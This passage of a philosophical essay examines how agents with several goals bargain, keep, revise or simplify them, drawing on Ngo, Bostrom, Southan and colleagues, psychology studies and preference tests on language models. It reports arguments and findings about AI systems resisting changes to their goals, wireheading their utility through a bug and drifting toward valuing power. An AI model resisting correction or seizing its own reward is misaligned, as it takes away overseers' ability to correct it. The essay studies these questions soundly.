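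Ngo accepted these points and said he had phrased the example lazily. But he thought such deals fail as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. Each side has a reason to lie about costs beforehand and to back out once it learns it will get nothing. An ally of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them.

Ngo also corrected the post. He had originally written that the best Alice and Bob could do was to agree on a probabilistic mixture, such as a coin toss between serving her and serving him. He then noticed that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't allow even this, because it requires one weighted sum, not a lottery over several. He now says that if they tossed a coin, they would no longer be maximizing expected utility as a pair, and whoever lost the toss would be strongly tempted to break the deal.

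A more general objection is that bargaining may be needed only once. If a deal wastes nothing, it maximizes some weighted sum of the goals' utilities. In the student's case, with utilities of √v for music and 2√f for friendship, Nash's rule gives ten hours to each, and so does maximizing a sum that gives music twice the weight of friendship. She could bargain among her goals once to set the weights, then maximize the weighted sum from then on. Where several plans tie, as the festival and the trip do, she could toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become.

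Ngo replied that agents often can't build the maximizer they would need. In a marriage, for example, each partner makes some decisions alone, and those decisions sometimes clash. The couple would waste less if one partner made all the decisions and gave proper weight to the other's wishes. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, since nothing would make the spouse keep giving weight to their wishes. So both partners keep some power and put up with the waste. Another critic suggested that two AIs could watch each other build a joint successor and check that it had the agreed goals. Ngo thought this might work for goals written out explicitly, but not for goals buried in a neural network that nobody can read.

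His reply is stronger for couples and countries than for the student. She pursues all her goals with the same memory and the same body, so she can usually tell when her pursuit of music has broken a bargain with her other goals. The miser may be closer to Ngo's example of a marriage, because his thrift would probably lead him to keep finding reasons to save after he had agreed to spend.

A coalition might also collapse into a single maximizer by choosing a leader at random. Ngo answered that a random leader is very inefficient, but this depends on the case. For the summer, a random leader gives each goal 5.5, and no plan in the table does better for both. For the student's free hours, with utilities of √v and √f, a leader would take all twenty hours. Each goal would then have an even chance of √20 or nothing, which averages about 2.2, while splitting the time equally would give each about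 3.2 for certain. Most goals have diminishing returns, so Ngo is probably right in most cases. He conceded that coalitions can still collapse, as countries fall into dictatorship, but thought that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries eventually. One reader pointed out that this has been true only since about the eighteenth century.

The same critic who raised the random leader also doubted that capable agents need subagents. A simple chess program has one goal and searches for moves that serve it. Even where an agent has parts, they may work together so well that it makes more sense to treat it as one thing. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but most people who see one take it for a single jellyfish. Ngo agreed that a good enough planner has no use for a coalition. He thinks real agents, including ones much more intelligent than people, fall far short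 of that. They benefit from a part that can object to a clever plan on the grounds that such plans usually fail, even if that part can't find the flaw.

### The missing mathematics

Ngo himself calls the theory vague and speculative. It specifies little about which procedures goals would choose, so it predicts much less than expected utility theory does. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, thinks agents made of other agents still lack a good formalism, and compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory. He wants one kind of mathematical object to represent both the whole and its parts, so that a company and its employees would both count as agents. He also wants the formalism to describe a whole that gains power at the expense of its parts, or one that treats them kindly.

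A reviewer of Kulveit's post illustrated one of the difficulties with a toy model. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, we can explain each player's choice as an attempt to be unpredictable. But we can't explain the tosses by treating the pair as a single agent for which tossing was better than any fixed choice. The expected utility of tossing is an average over the fixed choices, so at least one of them must be at least as good. The student's coin toss between the festival and the trip puzzles an observer for the same reason.

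*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) supplies some of the missing mathematics. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes and treats the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility for that outcome, so the agent most wants the outcome it thinks most likely. This makes more sense for a language model, which is trained to give high probabilities to the text it sees.

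They compare two ways to combine such agents. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here is an example with equal weights:

| | Play quartets | Practise alone | Go out with friends |
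|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Friendship | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Music and friendship each have an expected utility of −0.375 if their own probabilities alone determine what happens, −0.417 under the linear pool and −0.360 under the logarithmic one. Each goal does better under the logarithmic pool than under its own probabilities because multiplying favours the quartet, which suits both goals, over the activities on which they differ.

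Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others, and that logarithmic pooling can't either when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off, though some groups of agents are incompatible and no choice of weights will benefit them all. A member can also gain from a coalition while one of its own parts loses. For example, the quartet might serve the student's musical goal but set back one part of it, the wish to play solos.

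These results give some support to Ngo's complaint about random leaders, but they don't vindicate his attack on weighted sums. Utilities here are logarithms of probabilities, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding utilities, and the paper cites Harsanyi for this step. The coalition differs from an ordinary maximizer because it turns the sum back into probabilities and acts on those, so it sometimes practises alone even though quartets score highest. The model has no auctions or votes, and it doesn't explain why a goal that lost a vote would accept the result.

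## Whether a rational agent would keep, revise or simplify its own goals

A student who is tired of trading off music against friendship might wish she cared about only one. Would it be rational for her to take a pill that ended her love of the violin and changed nothing else about her?

She should refuse the pill according to her present utility function, √v + √f. Splitting her twenty free hours evenly scores about 6.3. If she took the pill, she would spend all twenty with her friends, which scores only about 4.5. Afterwards, though, she would judge her life by √f alone, scoring her new life at 4.5 and her old one at 3.2. She would then refuse an antidote for the same reason that she should now refuse the pill.

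### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom later argued in more general terms that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. In the usual illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

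The argument applies only to final goals, and it doesn't favour agents with few of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, a robot that already cared about both games would resist being made to stop caring about either. Similarly, the violinist now has a reason to keep her love of music, even if she had a reason at fifteen to avoid developing it.

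In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed a model in which each action an agent takes includes a choice of its utility function for the next step. They proved that this freedom is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current utility function.

In their example of what can go wrong, a program rewarded for winning at chess discovers a bug that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. If it evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then, it will enter the command and have no further reason to win at chess. It will leave the bug alone if it uses its present function instead and predicts the consequences.

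The result is about perfectly rational agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that it fails for agents whose rationality is limited, as everyone's is. But the tendency to preserve goals may be quite general. Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if those desires are chosen at random.

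An agent with a bias toward keeping its goals may still have reason to change them. According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a paperclip machine that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead should ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. Usually the answer is its current goal. But suppose a more powerful machine captures it and threatens to melt down every existing paperclip unless it switches. Switching would then serve its old goal better.

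Bostrom listed several less dramatic exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. It might change its goals because it wants to become compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In each case, the agent approves the change on the basis of its present goals.

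### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, denied that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguished means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, because its defenders want it to hold whatever an agent's ends are. But an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

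The three philosophers claim only that an AI system that abandoned its goals would not be making an instrumental mistake. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she wants a blue wall, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer wants one. The question is when she was irrational.

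One critic answered that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one unless she kept wanting it. If she had given away her paint that evening, everyone would agree that she had defeated her own aim, even though this would not have affected the wall until the next day.

Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agreed that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means you need later, but they made an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will never fail at a goal it still has. The critic replied that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it fails. This seems right. If Marian gave away her paint and a neighbour unexpectedly finished the wall, she would get what she wanted, but she would still have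 been foolish to give away the paint.

Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. If he is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if the timing argument is correct about each moment. Gustafsson would presumably disagree, since he holds that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice.

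### Goals that include their own preservation

Another critic thought the dispute depended on what it means to have a goal, and described two ways an agent could add up the value of its future:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

s₁ and s₂ are the states of the world at successive times, V₀ is the agent's present utility function, and V₁ and V₂ are its utility functions at those times. An agent that uses the first sum judges everything by its present goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal. An agent that uses the second judges each state by the goal it will have at the time. Like the chess program with the bug, it would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to satisfy, so it wouldn't be indifferent to changes in its goals.

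Southan replied that the timing argument doesn't assume either sum. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Southan argued that she fails at the goal only after it has stopped being hers, so abandoning it leads to no more failures at her own goals than keeping it would.

This reply is hard to turn into a rule for making choices. Suppose Ronya counts only failures at goals she still has, and there is a 10% chance that she will be too full for cake on Tuesday. Keeping the goal then brings 0.1 expected failures and dropping it brings none, so she should drop it, along with every other goal she might fail to achieve. If she counts successes instead, she should keep it. She is indifferent only if she counts failures and is certain to succeed. Southan and colleagues can answer that they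 were describing what rationality forbids, not how an agent should choose, but predicting what an agent will do with its goals requires knowing how it chooses.

Southan asked the critic whether keeping a goal is part of having it. The critic thought this was roughly true of some goals. Gandhi's objection to killing covers killings he might later want to commit, and a pure egoist would resist becoming an altruist. The critic expected people to build AI systems with goals of this kind, because human goals are like this, because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them, and because current systems already seem somewhat like this. Southan found that plausible, but pointed out that it is a narrower claim than Omohundro's or Bostrom's, which was meant to predict the behavior of even a mind quite unlike any we know.

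People seem to have some goals they would protect and others they would gladly lose. A commenter on *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that erased the desire for peace on earth, but would happily press one that erased a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved. The violinist can ask herself which of these desires her love of music resembles. Her critic has a point if she would be relieved to lose it, but if the thought of losing it appals her, she has a reason to protect it that doesn't depend on how it began. She may also be less happy without music, which would be a reason to keep her love of it even if Southan and colleagues are right. A machine without well-being would not share that reason.

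### Taking the means or giving up the end

Philosophers call the requirement to take the means or give up the end a wide-scope norm, because it forbids only having the end without intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* (2023) discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rationality simply required him to take the means, he would have to plan a murder. Under the wide-scope norm, he can instead give up the goal of staying in power or revise his belief that the murder is necessary.

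Marian can avoid incoherence in the same ways. If she gives up the goal of a blue wall by declining to press the button, she is coherent throughout. But if she still wants a blue wall until her interest fades overnight, then for that evening she has a goal, knows what it requires and doesn't do it. So the timing argument is most convincing when an agent drops a goal outright, and least convincing when it lets a goal it still has fade.

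Some philosophers object that the ways of satisfying the requirement aren't equally rational. It seems worse for the ruler to talk himself out of his belief than to give up power. Giving up the end may also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. This objection does little to weaken Southan and colleagues' argument. Someone who resigns from a club no longer has to pay its fees and breaks no rule by resigning, though she may have had no good reason to resign.

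An agent that preserved its goals perfectly could not satisfy the norm by giving up an end. If the ruler can change neither his intention nor his belief, he can comply only by planning the murder, and it seems to follow that he ought to plan it. Michael Bratman tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life. John Brunero replied that the ruler might not know his end was fixed, and that if he reflected carefully and then chose the means, he would still seem to be governing himself.

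### When beliefs change

An agent can preserve a goal only if the goal still makes sense to it. In *Value systematization*, Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants if you didn't believe in any gods. Similarly, a missionary whose only final goal is to save souls might become convinced that there are no souls. By her old goal, every action would then be equally good, since none would save any souls. She could conclude that nothing matters, but more likely she would come to care about something close to what she cared about before, such as people's characters or happiness. Her old goal doesn't determine which, because she never had to separate them while she believed in souls.

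Some corrections of this kind leave the goal unchanged. One of Ngo's critics gave the example of someone who is about to send money to a friend, discovers that she has the wrong account number, and corrects it. Her feelings about her friend stay the same.

Ngo offered a harder case, in which you care about a particular gear that happens to move a machine's piston. You then learn that the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, so there is no clear line between it and another gear. It might be simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston, even if someone swaps in a copy. The critic thought you would only be discovering what you had cared about all along, but Ngo thought your values could change without your having made a mistake.

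The same behaviour may fit two descriptions, that an agent is changing its goals or that it is discovering what it already wants, but the difference affects whether the agent tries to preserve its goals. An agent that believes it is only discovering what it wants has no reason to resist, so its goals could change a great deal through small steps that it regards as clarifications.

### Simplicity against conservatism

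Ngo thinks that agents also simplify goals that still make sense to them. The student who came to see the violin, mountain walks and good novels as instances of beauty was systematizing her values in this way. Ngo compares this to scientific progress, such as when physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as scientists have to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, agents have to balance a new value's simplicity against preserving their existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

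His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. They gain clear answers to questions that their old values left open, but must accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. The view therefore appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values. In his other examples, people give up less. A person's concern for her family and friends may widen to include strangers, or a child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements. But people rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food.

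As a toy example of this balance, suppose the student can keep her goals as they are or simplify them in one of two ways. Each option gets a penalty of *k* points per goal, plus some points for how much it departs from what she cares about now.

| Goals | Number of goals | Departure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, walks, novels, friendship | 4 | 0 | 4k |
| Beauty, friendship | 2 | 1 | 2k + 1 |
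| Pleasure | 1 | 4 | k + 4 |

If *k* is below 0.5, she does best to keep all four goals. Between 0.5 and 3, she should settle on beauty and friendship, and above 3 she should become a hedonist. Ngo gives no such formula, and nobody knows how to measure either quantity properly. Counting goals is especially crude, because how simple a goal is depends on the concepts an agent already has. A simple goal, such as maximizing the world's welfare, can also be complicated to pursue.

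Systematization can reverse the process Allport described by turning an end into a means. Honesty, for example, might become a means for someone who becomes a utilitarian. Ngo worries about similar changes in AI systems. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and a stockpile of resources might come to value power over the world. A system that values obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions. He thinks such changes would be hard to predict or detect.

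But he doubts that a system would simplify its values until it cared only about making some tiny molecular shape, because its earlier self would regard that goal as alien and resist it. Conservatism therefore partly preserves a system's goals, although it allows changes that a system set on preserving its goals exactly would refuse.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Someone who wants a successful career might end up caring about one particular ambition, and someone who values friendship might end up caring mainly about a few friends. An AI system that wants resources in general, but trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, might come to want just money.

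Uniting values and discarding them can work together. If an agent unites all but one of its values, it could then make its values much simpler by discarding the one left over. For a student who had united everything else under beauty, that might be friendship.

### Why would simplicity win?

A critic of Ngo's account asked why an agent would want to replace its goals with a simpler one. Suppose it values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers a simpler value, W, that explains them. Adopting W changes nothing if it always leads to the same choices, and if it sometimes leads to different ones, the agent will get less of what it now wants. At most, the agent should use W as a rule of thumb and check now and then that it still serves X, Y and Z. To replace them with W, the agent would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to override whole groups of its other values. The critic added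 that having no values at all would be simplest, so something would also have to stop this desire from eliminating all of the agent's values.

The critic had another explanation for what Ngo observed. People think about the world at several levels. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and goes into politics may try to improve the economy for their sake. An ideal agent would remember why it cared about the economy, but people forget and come to care about the economy for its own sake. On this account, systematization is another case of a means turning into an end.

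Ngo replied that the critic was treating the old values as more definite than they are. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the track to stop it. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether you use a lever or your hands. These judgements conflict, so people who want an answer to the next such case will have to revise at least one of them.

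The critic pointed out that people do eventually choose, which suggests that they weigh one value against another. Ngo answered that this only moves the problem to choosing the weights, which the old values don't determine. But an agent could deal with conflicts as they arise by adding exceptions, such as "in this situation, loyalty beats honesty". Another commenter compared this to strong chess players, whose judgement improves but becomes more complicated as they learn more exceptions to the principles they began with.

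Ngo concluded that agents will systematize their values insofar as they value simplicity, and also insofar as their concepts are incomplete and they want well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. The second claim is stronger, because every real agent has incomplete concepts. But not everyone wants a preference about everything. The student who can't rank medicine against the orchestra may be content to leave it that way, and Raz would see nothing wrong with that.

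An agent could simplify its goals in some ways without a special drive to do so. If the student had a faint interest in stamps that her other goals always outweighed, she could lose it without acting any differently. Bostrom's exception about the resources needed to store goals covers this case, but it gives her no reason to drop any goal that affects what she does.

### Where reflection leads

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects the first highly capable artificial minds to be a mess, with no separate part that contains a goal. The goals such a mind eventually pursues will depend on how it reflects on and resolves its internal tensions. Soares thinks that by the time it is far more intelligent than people, it will at least behave as if it were organized around a particular objective and will no longer let anyone change it.

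In a talk that Self-Aware Systems posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said he expected self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. He imagined a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers, and so has to decide how to weigh the two whenever it is about to act.

Soares forecasts that a capable agent will stop undoing its own work, which it could do while keeping an objective with several parts. In a discussion of the forecast, one commenter imagined an AI that sets out to make water and then learns that there are two sorts, ordinary and heavy. Part of it might favour one sort and part the other, so that it keeps undoing its own work. It might instead decide that it only ever wanted heavy water, or settle on 90% heavy water and 10% ordinary. Either decision would stop it undoing its own work, but the 90/10 split leaves the AI with two things it wants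 and a fixed way to divide its resources between them.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that intelligent agents don't naturally have fixed final goals or a single utility function. In its account, as in Land's history of values, evolution turned useful things such as play and friendship into ends for people and other mammals. Values, on this view, are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, and they keep changing. Subagents like those in Ngo's coalitions fit this view better, but according to the essay, even they often have fixed preferences.

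One reply to the essay proposed a middle position, in which an agent's values will interfere with one another less over time and the agent will remove the inconsistencies it notices among things it cares about a lot. But it won't need or want to maximize expected utility in every part of its life, because that would mean changing itself in ways that conflict with its present values.

The essay's author similarly would refuse a pill that would turn them into a maximizer with one simple utility function. This is Gandhi's argument used in defense of complicated agents. Goal preservation gives a person with many situation-dependent values a reason not to exchange them for a simple one.

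Other readers were unconvinced. One expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to refine its tangle of influences into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. This reader accepted that full coherence would take too much computation for any real agent, but thought an agent could still become far more coherent than people are. Another pointed out that an agent could leave its own values alone and build a separate machine that maximizes expected utility. The author replied that nobody knows how to design such a machine, but the reader thought that might change within a few years.

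The refusal is also less decisive than it looks, because a pill could change much less, without making anyone's values simple. The academic who paid $60 to end up with the contract she started with might gladly take a pill that reversed one preference, so that her preferences were no longer circular. Another pill could give the student a ranking of medicine and the orchestra. Neither career is better by her present preferences, so goal preservation gives her little reason to take that pill or to refuse it.

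The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on how far an agent's conflicts extend. Kim thought that people could be coherent one decision at a time, and an agent whose decisions rarely affect one another can stop once it has resolved the few conflicts that arise. But if an agent uses one stock of time, money or computing power for everything, any two of its goals can compete. Removing those conflicts one at a time would move it towards a single set of exchange rates between its goals. Soares's forecast is more plausible for a machine that plans on a vast scale, and the middle position for people.

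## Evidence from people and from language models

Several of these disputes depend partly on how agents behave. The violinist's critic thinks that people who pursue a means for long enough can lose track of what it was for. Someone who wants the violinist to unify her goals may think that having several makes her unhappy. Soares expects capable minds to stop undoing their own work. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested claims like these, although no such test can show which goals anyone ought to have.

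### Working for points

*Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments on what it calls a medium, a token such as points or money that people earn and then trade for something they want. In one experiment, students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose vanilla, because most people like it better and it also took less work.

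Another group chose between a six-minute task that earned 60 points and a seven-minute task that earned 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla but needed 100 for the pistachio. According to AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, a summary of the paper, more than half did the longer task and took the pistachio.

Both groups could get the same ice cream for the same work, so the points seem to have changed the choices of at least a quarter of the second group. The shorter task gave 10 points a minute and the longer one gave about 14, which made the longer one look better. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They also found that a medium such as points can make an uncertain reward look certain.

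A student who preferred vanilla and worked longer for pistachio made a mistake by her own standards, so the critic is right that a means can distract people from its end. But the experiment doesn't show that the points became a final goal. The students spent them on ice cream, and presumably few would have worked the extra minute if they had known the ice cream had run out. Allport's miser, by contrast, keeps hoarding when he no longer needs the money. The students could have avoided the mistake by ignoring the points and asking themselves which ice cream they wanted.

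### Conflicting goals and well-being

*Conflict Among Personal Strivings*, by Robert Emmons and Laura King (1988), is the classic study of whether conflict between goals goes with unhappiness. Emmons and King asked a few dozen undergraduates to list their strivings, meaning the things they typically tried to do, and to rate for each pair whether success in one would help or harm the other. The students also rated how ambivalent they felt about each striving. Those with more conflict and ambivalence reported more negative moods, more depression and more physical complaints. A year later, the earlier ratings still predicted the students' physical complaints. In a second small study, people acted less on strivings that conflicted with their other strivings, but thought about them more.

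In a 2017 meta-analysis, *Goal conflict and psychological well-being*, Gray and colleagues found that people with more conflict between their goals tended to be more distressed and less satisfied with their lives. The studies they pooled are hard to combine, though, because researchers have defined and measured goal conflict in many different ways.

This evidence is mostly correlational, and the causation could run the other way, since depression may make people more likely to see their goals as conflicting. In 2018, researchers surveyed more than 200 young adults and asked about their symptoms again a month later. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* reports that conflict between goals and ambivalence about them were each associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse. A month may be too short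 for any harm to appear, but the result gives some reason to doubt that conflict makes people unhappy.

In *Goal conflict and well-being*, Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that conflict between goals, ambivalence about them, and a gap between how people are and how they would like to be are all bad for well-being. They concluded that "self-concordance", which is roughly how well people's goals fit their own interests and values, is good for it. Of the four, goal conflict had the weakest evidence.

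This is a problem for the view that the violinist should give up music for the sake of her happiness. She might have less conflict without it, but she would lose a goal that fits her interests very well, and the evidence that such goals are good for people is stronger than the evidence that conflict is bad for them. She would also do better to reduce the conflict than the number of goals. Ten goals form 45 pairs that might conflict and two goals form only one, but one bad pair can cause more trouble than 45 compatible ones. If she plays quartets with her friends, for example, she can keep both music and friendship as final goals with little conflict between them.

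If later studies proved that conflict between goals makes people miserable, the student would have a reason to avoid it insofar as she wants to be happy. She might still accept some distress to have both music and friends, and the studies would not imply that this is irrational.

### Many roles as protection

Having several distinct roles might also protect people when one of them goes badly. A student who fails a violin audition may be less upset if she thinks of herself as a biologist and a good friend as well as a violinist, because she has other things to feel good about. The psychologist Patricia Linville tested this in *Self-Complexity as a Cognitive Buffer Against Stress-Related Illness and Depression* (1987).

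She gave about a hundred students cards with 33 traits on them and asked them to sort the traits into groups, each describing one aspect of themselves, using a trait more than once if they liked. They also reported stressful events, moods and illnesses, both then and two weeks later. After a lot of stress, students with more complex pictures of themselves were less prone to depression, flu and other illnesses.

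Linville's measure of complexity was

H = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

where n is the number of traits and nᵢ is the number that share a particular combination of groups. Suppose there are only eight traits. If a student puts all of them in one group, H is 3 − 3 = 0. If she puts four under "musician" and the other four under "friend", H is 3 − 2 = 1. But if she puts two under "musician" only, two under "friend" only, two under both and two under neither, H rises to 3 − 1 = 2. That is a strange result, because her two roles now overlap, and overlap is supposed to let trouble spread from one role to the other.

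In *Self-Complexity and Well-Being* (2002), Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg reviewed about 70 studies. People with more self-complexity were on average no happier, and if anything slightly less happy. The evidence that complexity protects people under stress was mixed. Linville's study followed students over time, which makes it more informative than a single survey. But nobody assigned the students their roles, so those who cope well for some other reason may also describe themselves in more varied ways.

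A simple argument for separate activities still holds, whether or not complex people catch less flu. Suppose that in any year the student has a 10% chance of losing her music and an independent 10% chance of losing her friendships. The chance of losing both is 1%. If all her friends are in her quartet and it has a 10% chance of breaking up in a quarrel, the chance of losing both is 10%. The quartet gave her more of each good than dividing her time did, but one quarrel could end both. She can weigh that risk with an ordinary utility function.

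### What forced choices reveal about language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can give it hundreds of choices, repeat each one many times, and check whether its answers are consistent with one another.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models of different sizes over 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

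They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

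Fitted utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like the academic's preferences among the three contracts. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. The largest models' valuations of gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the possible results.

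To test whether models value things as means to ends, the researchers also described 20 situations in which either of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad ending. For example, one start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, an agent that wants the starts only as means should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So these models seem to value some things as means, based on what those things are likely to lead to. Since the test covers only 20 artificial cases, it can't rule out that a model also has something like the violinist's love of playing.

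Mazeika and colleagues also gave models descriptions of futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument for goal preservation. However, the models were only choosing between descriptions, and the researchers don't claim that the models would resist an actual change.

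#### What the fitted utilities leave out

The forced choices give a model no way to express incomparability. If the violinist had to answer "A" or "B" about the orchestra and medicine, she would pick one, and might even pick the same one every time. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete, but a small-improvement test would be more revealing. They could add £100 to the option the model turned down in a close choice and see whether that reliably changed the answer.

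Consistent choices at one time also don't guarantee consistency over time. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted the future hyperbolically, meaning that the value it placed on a reward fell steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grew. This pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent values a sum n months away at the sum divided by 1 + 0.1n. It values $1,200 in fifteen months at $480 today and $1,000 in twelve months at about $455, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately, while the $1,200 is three months away and worth about $923 to the agent, so it prefers the $1,000. If it pays to switch, it has been money-pumped over the course of a year. The researchers didn't test whether the models would switch, but an agent with these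 valuations could be exploited this way even if its preferences were never circular on any one day.

A good fit to a utility function also does not make an agent's values sensible. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A perfectly consistent utility function can include such an exchange rate. The study therefore supports the claim that larger models come closer to coherence in the strong sense, but not the claim that coherence makes an agent's goals better.

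The study by Mazeika and colleagues also doesn't show what makes models more coherent. Grace and Bales discussed agents that become more coherent because they lose something when they are incoherent, but nobody trained these models by running money pumps on them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models come to have similar utilities because their training data overlaps, and the same data might also explain why their choices are coherent.

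### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that a researcher can easily fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They thought it better to test whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from the earlier study and built seven-step "ladders" from the worst version of each outcome to the best. The steps differ in the strength of some feature, such as the severity of a recession, rather than in the number of items. One language model wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and another model checked that each step was a real improvement. One hundred ladders passed. The researchers then asked models to choose between each step and each of the same 30 unrelated statements, repeating every question 20 times.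 A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one. This gives 3,000 tests per model.

Six models took the test both with and without "reasoning", which means writing out a chain of thought before answering. Their scores are the percentages of the 3,000 comparisons that they passed:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
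| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning improved five of the six scores, by as much as 33 percentage points, but worsened GLM-4.5's. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the even smaller Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make them more coherent, though they haven't tested this.

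The average score across all 16 model versions tested was 59.5%. This understates how well the models did, because each ladder has six steps up and one small dip anywhere counts as a failure. A model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 60% of the comparisons. The researchers recognized that the test is strict and added two gentler ones, which showed that most models responded to the improvements in roughly the right direction.

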